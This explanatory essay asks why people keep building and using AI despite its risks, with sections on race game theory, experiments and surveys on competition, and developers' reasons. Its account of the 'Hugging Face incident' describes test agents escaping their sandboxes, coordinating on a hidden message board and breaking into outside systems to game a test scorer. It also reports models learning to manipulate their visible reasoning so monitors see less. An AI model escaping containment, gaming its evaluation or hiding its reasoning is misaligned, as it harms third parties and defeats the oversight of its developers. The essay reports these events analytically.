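# Why people keep building and using AI despite recognising its risks

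## The question and the people it concerns

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say they could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, yet keep building them. Investors who have heard the warnings fund the work, governments that have heard them promote the industry, and many people who worry about AI use it every day. Why they do so is several questions, because a researcher, a chief executive and a student with an essay due may have quite different reasons and may not have the same danger in mind.

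The mismatch was unusually plain in the autumn of 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI had by then begun training a significantly more powerful model than Astra.

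Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models, made similar statements. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on 8 September, two colleagues who stayed backed his account of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

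The companies did respond to these warnings. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety criteria, though it then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that at the end of that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. The question is therefore why such grave warnings have led to delays and partial pauses but no general halt.

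### What a frontier developer does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They train a model by repeating a fairly simple optimisation step an enormous number of times on very large computers. Pachocki describes the result as "grown more than designed": researchers can study small mechanisms inside it, but nobody can fully describe how the whole works, and the results of a large training run sometimes surprise the people who started it. The developer then tests the model, sells access to it and, increasingly, uses it inside the company. "Building AI" covers all these activities, and a company can stop one without stopping the others. For example, it can withhold a model from the public and still use it to write code for the next one.

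That last possibility leads to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one without people doing the work. Nobody has announced the complete loop, but parts of it exist. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that, by OpenAI's own figures, one day of a researcher's labour now comes with 3.1 days of work by machines. The worry is that if each generation arrives sooner than the last, people may have no time to find out whether a system is safe before it has produced the next one. Anthropic's November measures include a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models.

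People discussing why developers keep building AI often use the economic term "incentive", which means anything that makes one option more attractive than another to whoever is choosing. Money is the obvious example, and Quartz noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Standing among one's peers and the fear of losing a lead are also incentives.

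In a collective action problem, each party acts in its own interest and helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Suppose two developers would both prefer an extra year of safety testing. Each expects to lose customers to the other if it waits, so neither waits, and both do less testing than they wanted. This can happen even when both developers mean well and understand the danger.

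### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the alarm in September stemmed from an event in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents, which are programs that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. It placed the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that it had tried to cut off from the internet and from one another. It had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

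OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. Agents left one another messages through a piece of shared software, got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. No person had directed them to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

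OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve because of an error in the test. OpenAI's own count supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198.

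The two accounts of the motive differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the attack served mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, since the agents could already produce the answers but wrongly reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's account includes this factor too. The outside investigation lasted only six days, took place on OpenAI's premises, and dealt mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

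The weeks before the attack are at least as useful as the attack itself for understanding why people carry on. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to the tests, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI shut down the affected software on 5 July, after an outage, but resumed the tests two days later, and the managers handling the response did not know what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

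OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", tightened its controls and delayed some training. It released Astra about six weeks after going public. The incident is evidence that capable agents can get round technical controls and do damage nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would require systems that people could not shut down afterwards.

### Which danger, and whose reasons

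Loss of control, the kind of risk that the Hugging Face incident brought to mind, means that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human well-being and people cannot stop them. Misuse means that people deliberately use capable AI to do harm, for instance to design a new virus. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* sorts most fears of extinction under these two headings and adds lesser catastrophes, such as cyberattacks that bring down power grids or financial systems. Job loss is a different kind of worry, because it could happen without a rogue system or a malicious person if the technology works exactly as its makers hope.

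People accept some of these risks and reject others. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, doubts that AI will wipe out humanity but fears that some humans will use it to oppress and kill others. Amodei also separates the risks, writing in an essay covered by SiliconANGLE (2026) that people's misuse of AI would still need to be dealt with even if everyone could be sure that AI would not "go rogue". But the two risks may overlap. Pachocki expects that an agent trained to do harm could go well beyond what its operator intended, which would turn misuse into loss of control.

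People's views on whether to build powerful AI depend partly on which danger they have in mind. If they mainly fear that a criminal or a hostile state will get hold of it, then having a careful developer build it first looks like defence. Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly. If they mainly fear that nobody will be able to control such a system, a careful developer getting there first helps less, unless it uses the time gained by being ahead to work on safety.

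The people involved are also in different positions. An individual researcher can choose where to work and can resign, but is one of many. An executive can change what a whole company does, but answers to its owners. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, before settling around $1.3 trillion. OpenAI was also preparing to list. As Nolan points out, both companies must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus they file before listing. Their investors can therefore hardly claim they weren't warned. Some investors reject such warnings. David Sacks, an investor who also informally advises President Trump, regards Anthropic's as part of an attempt to burden smaller competitors with regulation.

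Governments could bind every company within their borders at once, but in the United States they have mostly declined to. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, agreed that guardrails were necessary but did not want to lose the country's edge over China, and that Trump expected AI to be "more good than bad". The White House had asked leading developers to voluntarily submit models for testing before release.

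Users are the largest group and individually the least powerful. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet benefits within seconds, and adds so little revenue and demand that stopping would hardly affect the industry. The same explanation is unlikely to cover both this person and Pachocki.

### Three people who look alike from outside

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the AI doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. An engineer who agrees with him and does not believe in the risk may be mistaken about AI, but it is not puzzling that this engineer keeps building it.

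Some people who build AI believe it is dangerous and still think that taking part is right. According to Coxon, his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the danger but expect no rival to behave as responsibly as they would, so they conclude that they had better develop the technology first. Others think the possible benefits justify the risk. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, but has also said that AI could lead to a world without poverty or disease. One can dispute every step of this reasoning and still accept that people who believe it are doing what they think is right.

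The remaining engineer thinks that taking part is wrong and does it anyway. Only this engineer shows a gap between judgement and action in the strict sense, meaning a difference between what a person thinks they ought to do and what they do.

Commentators tend to assume that AI builders are like this last engineer. Derek Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) contrasts the builders' pleas for the world to make them slow down with their work, which speeds AI up. He imagines a later species reading the record and concluding that these people were deluded. The contrast is real, but it fits the second engineer just as well. Pachocki writes that he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively, but also that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. These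 statements can both be sincere. A person may believe that everyone ought to slow down together, and also that one company slowing down alone would lose its influence and make nobody safer. Pachocki does say, however, that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to.

The cases also overlap. Some developers have "talked themselves into continuing to work", according to the Slate journalist Ian Prasad Philbrick, quoted in The Week. Such a developer now sincerely thinks that taking part is right, but might not if their career didn't depend on it. Outsiders have little evidence to distinguish this from an honest change of mind, and the developer may find it almost as hard to tell.

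### Five explanations and where they part

Each of the five explanations fits some of these people better than others. The first is that developers keep going because, if one slowed down alone, its rivals would take the lead and the danger would remain. The second is that many builders believe, rightly or wrongly, that they do more good by working on AI than by staying out of it. The third is that money, status and curiosity reward people for staying, whatever they think of the risk. The fourth, from moral philosophy and psychology, is that judging something wrong often doesn't motivate people enough to stop doing it. The fifth is that organisations divide the work so finely that few employees ever face the whole decision as their own.

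Several of these can be true at once, even of one person. They do make different predictions, and three questions help to separate them.

If most of the people who build AI privately do not believe in the risk, there is little for moral weakness to explain in their decision to keep building it. Their public warnings would then need an explanation, perhaps that they are marketing, as some critics suspect.

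Does it matter if one person or one company refuses? The psychologist whose article appeared in Down To Earth expects companies to replace the staff who quit over safety. If that is right, staying adds little harm, and the case for working from the inside looks stronger than it would if refusing could slow the work or lead others to refuse too.

If competition drives AI developers, a credible agreement to slow down together should be enough to change their behaviour. If they would continue even then, money, curiosity or conviction must matter more than the talk of a race suggests.

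## The view that competition leaves no developer free to slow down alone

The competition argument starts from a developer that takes the danger seriously, as Pachocki and Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic do. Safety work takes staff, computing power and time that a developer could use to make its models more capable. Whoever first builds a powerful enough system gains a lot of money and influence over how the technology develops. A developer that slows down alone risks losing both, and another company, perhaps one that has done less testing, still builds the dangerous system.

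The same reasoning can apply to governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such a race would also leave less time for alignment work and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The argument depends on what each developer gains and loses from each choice, and doesn't require anyone to be greedy or reckless. One way to write down those gains and losses is game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

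### Two companies and one choice

Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down for a year of safety work and racing. A higher number below means the company likes that outcome more.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Both companies end up with 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing down.

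This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company still gains a point by breaking its word. A warning may not help either. If both companies learn that AI is more dangerous than they thought, and every outcome in the table becomes one point worse, each still does better by racing. A developer could therefore sincerely revise its view of the risk without changing its behaviour. A penalty that falls only on racing would change the companies' incentives. If a regulator took two points from any company that raced, each would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

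The 4 is the number most open to dispute, because it is right only if a company racing alone gains more from its lead than it loses from the extra danger. If the danger to the winner were great enough, the 4 would drop below 3, and the companies would be in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

### Trading safety for speed

Real developers also decide how much safety work to do, which a choice between two options cannot represent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s,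 so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The maximum, μ, represents how much ability matters relative to cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 10, one point rarely decides the race, but if μ is 0.1, it nearly always does.

The remaining parameter, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. A team doesn't care who builds the AI if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

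If two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 start at total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI works in 90% of those wins, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team's payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team reduces its safety slightly in response to the others until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its level alone.

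The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success more than a rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
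- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n.

The ratchet stops where the gain equals the cost, that is, where se/μ = 1/n. Rearranging gives:

s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 1/5, which gives an 80% chance. The teams gain nothing from this danger, because they have all cut their precautions equally and each has the same chance of winning as before. With two teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had stayed at total safety.

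In the formula, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 returns two teams to total safety but raises the safety of five teams only from 0.2 to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The number of competitors also matters in a recent economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its fixed pool of resources towards speed.

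The results depend heavily on enmity (e), and a high value is hard to defend if "disaster" includes human extinction, because a company that loses to a competitor loses revenue and standing but its staff survive. If e is 0.1 and μ is 1, the formula gives total safety for any number of teams up to ten. A few developers would then race dangerously only if cutting corners mattered far more than ability. Coxon's former colleagues might answer that they mind a rival winning because the rival would be careless. The simplest version of the model cannot represent this worry, because every team in it ends up equally careful.

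### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about where they stand. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 1/3 when each team knows only its own, and 5/12 when every team knows everyone's.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it finds that it is weak. In this example, a team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. This is dangerous when even the strongest team is weak, because the winner will then have cut its precautions to compensate for its weakness.

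When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the leading team's advantage in capability is Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The second team gives up once the added risk outweighs the gain from winning, which happens when the leader's safety level is Δ/e. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be careful, while two evenly matched teams take no precautions. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one safety level for all these situations, and extreme risks would be needless if it were comfortably ahead.

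In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge. When enmity is low and ability matters little, public knowledge, where every team knows everything, can be safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only about itself.

Keeping progress secret may reduce AI developers' temptation to cut corners in a single contest, but it may also undermine an arrangement that has to last for years. Each team in the model chooses once and can't respond to what the others do later, so the model doesn't show that developers should be secretive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the firms are level, they both pause if their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety research, and race if they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports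 that in a very similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A likely reason is that a firm can't match a rival's restraint if it can't see it.

### When racing is a dilemma at all

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that developers tend to imitate those that earn more, an approach called evolutionary game theory. They simulate 100 developers that race against one another in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and conditional developers start safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

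A race consists of many rounds, with a modest income in each round and a large prize at the end. Developers that skip precautions save money and, in the main example, work 1.5 times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that a developer who skips precautions loses the prize. If all developers skip precautions, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, so they would be better off being safe if 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p must exceed about 0.33. But for careful behaviour to spread by imitation, p must exceed 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 0.78, because careless developers arrive before careful ones and take the whole prize.

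When the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would all earn more if they were careful, yet carelessness prevails. This is the only range in which the short race is a dilemma. Above 0.78, developers have enough reason to be careful without regulation, and below 0.33 they earn more on average if they are all careless. Han and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should find out which range a race falls in before intervening, because restraint could do harm when the risk is low.

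That advice needs qualifying where AI could kill people who have no part in the race. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the simulated developers. By that measure, a 30% chance of a setback falls in what they call the "innovation zone", where the developers are better off as a group if they skip precautions. A 30% chance of a disaster that also struck the public would need a calculation that included the harm to the public.

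They also find that with more than two teams, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks, and there is no level of risk at which developers are careful of their own accord. A larger group is more likely to include a developer that never takes precautions, and that developer wins. In very long races, however, steady income matters more than a distant prize, so careful and conditional developers become common. The remaining conflict is that they would sometimes earn more by taking greater risks.

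A company that thinks powerful AI is two years away therefore has more reason to cut corners than one that thinks it is thirty years away, even if the danger is the same. Han and colleagues note that talk about how close the goal is might itself affect how the race develops, though their model does not include this.

### What people did in an experimental race

Simulated developers follow programmed rules, so the models can't show how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a version of the race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company competing for technological supremacy.

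In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

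Each Unsafe choice increased a player's risk of a personal setback. Players who chose Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group, and those who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, and those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 55.8% of choices from the second round onwards were Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%.

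Players did choose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But the researchers had not originally planned to include this group. They added it after the earlier results differed from their model's predictions.

To help interpret these figures, the table shows the points a player could expect from the whole race if both players stuck to one choice throughout, according to the paper's formulas.

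| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against an always Safe rival | Share of Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

A player who always chose Safe against an always Unsafe rival could expect only 5.4 points, whatever the maximum risk. None of the three versions is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for players who stick to one choice. With a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would do worse. With 60% or 90%, the best reply is to match the rival's choice, as in an assurance game. The analysis is more complicated for players who can change their choice from round to round, because they have more options.

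In the 60% and 90% groups, many people chose Unsafe although both players could have done much better by staying Safe. They may have distrusted each other. But Unsafe also earned a higher immediate reward in every round, whatever the other player did, and some players may have chosen it for that reason.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not set out to test. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The association remained in their more detailed regressions but was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, where the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

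The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker still, even though the paper takes its title from this effect. Players who were behind after both had chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe (p = 0.048) when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move. The p-value was 0.113 without that adjustment and 0.064 in the preregistered type of analysis. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this result was not significant either. It is reasonable to treat the effect of falling behind as a hypothesis for another experiment.

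The experiment also does not show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant. They also acknowledge that the link between a participant's choice and the rival's last move might not be causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

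The experiment also differs from AI development in who bore the risk. A setback cost the player a few pounds and harmed nobody else. People might take more care if their choices endangered strangers, but a company whose mistakes would mostly hurt the public has less to lose from carelessness than these players did. The experiment can't show which of these effects matters more.

### What experts expect from competition

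Many AI specialists nevertheless regard competition as one of the main dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states racing for an advantage become more likely to release unsafe AI.

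The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, they put the chance that these dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the financial threshold is a much lower bar than extinction.

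That estimate assumes that companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the experts thought the chance would fall to 7%. The drop was among the largest for any risk in the survey, which may mean that the experts consider competition fairly manageable. Saeri and colleagues point out that it may also reflect the higher initial estimate, which had further to fall. The survey's description of these efforts was brief, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

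Saeri and colleagues' explanation of the danger resembles the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to society. They conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, and the experts assigned a high degree of responsibility to governments and regulators alongside developers.

The survey is good evidence that specialists find the competition argument convincing, but it doesn't test the argument. Its percentages are averages of personal judgements, and many of the experts had presumably already encountered the same theory. One of the survey's many co-authors, The Anh Han, also worked on both the evolutionary model and the experiment.

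### From the models to real companies

The models show that people can end up in a dangerous race even when they all understand the danger and would all prefer to go slower. Taking part in such a race therefore doesn't prove that a developer disbelieves its own warnings.

Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in such a race depends on quantities that the models assume, such as how much the first company to arrive would gain, how much time it would save by cutting safety work and how bad it would consider a rival's success. Small changes in these quantities can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, or remove the conflict altogether. The answer also depends on the form of the race. *IAEA Solution* (2022) notes that many models of technology races, including Armstrong and colleagues', are static and have a known endpoint. AI developers have no agreed finish line, and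 they respond to one another for years.

The models also represent each company as a single player with a single set of preferences, but a frontier developer contains researchers who want more time, executives who answer to investors, and lawyers who worry about liability. An online participant deciding alone over a £2 prize is a poor substitute for such an organisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. The finding that players often copy an Unsafe move is evidence about one small step, and it does not show whether a board of directors would accept a chance of human extinction because a competitor had done so.

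It is also hard to tell whether developers race because of competitive pressure or for other reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure and corporate indifference as separate factors that make AI more dangerous. But as long as its rivals keep going, a company that races reluctantly behaves the same way as one that would race anyway for the money.

The delays of autumn 2026 count against the strictest version of the argument. In the two-company table, slowing down alone is never the better choice, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed new AI models. The model with a variable safety level allows for such delays, since a developer with a comfortable lead can take more care. A company may also fear the damage an accident would do to its own business. But OpenAI soon released a successor, and Anthropic postponed its next training run rather than cancelling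 it. Competition seems more likely to limit how long and how far a developer slows down than to prevent it from slowing down at all.

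## The view that taking part is better than abstaining

The models of competition describe developers that would like to slow down but would lose out to rivals if they did. Many people who build AI say instead that they considered staying out and decided that taking part would do more good. If they mean it, they are acting on their own judgement, and there is no inconsistency to explain. They may still be wrong about AI, their rivals or themselves.

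The AI researcher Jeff Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, although he says he has lost sleep over the risks. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons. He expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, he wants to help make self-improving AI safe because he thinks humanity will inevitably build it, and he thinks the methods he works on can make AI safer. Amodei and others add that a careful leading company can change how its rivals behave. Builders often give these reasons together, but each needs its own evidence.

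### The benefits outweigh the risks

Clune hopes superintelligence could cure all diseases, give everyone a nearly free personal education and create abundance without further damage to ecosystems. He expects massive disruption along the way but concludes that the technology is likely to be "massively net beneficial".

Amodei's reasons are partly personal. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He started out as a biologist and, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He soon saw serious risks as well, and wondered whether to work in the field at all. But AI Impacts' *Views of prominent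 AI developers on risk from AI* quotes him as saying in 2017 that "not building AI isn't an option", because he doubted that civilisation would survive another century or two without it.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, similarly told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He doubts, for instance, that countries will act together quickly enough to deal with climate change without new technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls working towards prosperity for everyone a "moral obligation", according to PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it*. He also described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" in a 2023 interview that AI Impacts quotes.

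AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives these hopes some support. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis says that the company gave away about 200 million predicted structures and that around three million researchers use the system. This is good evidence that AI can speed up science, but because AlphaFold is a specialised tool, it does little to show that science needs a superintelligence that people might fail to control.

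Hassabis told Perrigo that anything his company does must have benefits that "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm. He also said that researchers don't yet know enough to quantify the risk of AI seeking power or escaping control. A developer would seem to need at least a rough estimate of that risk to apply his test.

How strongly the benefits favour building advanced AI also depends on the alternative. All its possible cures count if the alternative is never to build it, but only the benefits lost during the delay count if the alternative is to build it five years later with better safeguards. That delay would be a terrible loss for someone who is ill now, but a catastrophe could permanently deprive everyone of the benefits. The case for building advanced AI at some point is therefore stronger than the case for building it quickly. Amodei himself argued in September 2026 that an extra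 year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

### Others will build it anyway

Clune calls self-improving AI inevitable. Hassabis gives an economic reason for a similar prediction, telling Axios (2025) that powerful AI agents "are going to be built" because they will be more useful. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

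Calling AI "inevitable" can mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody else would build it just as soon if a particular company stayed out. The company avoids responsibility for the timing only if the second claim is true. If its work brings dangerous AI forward by two years, the world has two years less to prepare, even if the technology was always going to arrive. How much one company's refusal would delay the technology is an empirical question.

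Some critics reject the prediction that AI will be built even if some developers abstain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei, by saying in an earlier essay that others would go ahead regardless, in effect affirmed his commitment to racing. Such predictions may also be partly self-fulfilling, because a government that hears from leading developers that nobody can stop AI has less reason to try.

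Amodei, however, thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. He says people used to imagine that building it was like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. His position is coherent, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone should found another AI company, because someone who thinks AI is inevitable and wants it to be safe could also work for a regulator or test other companies' models.

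### Safety research needs capable systems

One argument for building the most capable systems is that researchers can't learn to control a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI development made little sense for this reason. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

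Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that grew out of general progress in AI. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was key to training early AI assistants. People judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The second is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before answering and look for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI could develop this method only once it had models that reasoned in writing. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it now expects to need AI systems as research partners to make enough progress on alignment.

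Clune works on open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new discoveries. He and his colleagues have used them to search automatically for surprising abilities and failures in leading AI models, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. He has also co-written papers warning that these algorithms carry their own risks, because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

Progress can also weaken a safety method that it made possible. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and have become much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down.

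The argument also supports studying capable models more than it supports building the next one, since researchers could keep learning from today's models while nobody trained a stronger one. In September 2026, Amodei used much the same reasoning to argue for slowing down, calling current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into alignment. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has to explain why it would learn more from a new model than from further work on the old ones. Otherwise the argument would justify building new models indefinitely, because there will always be something to learn from a more capable system.

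### A careful company at the front

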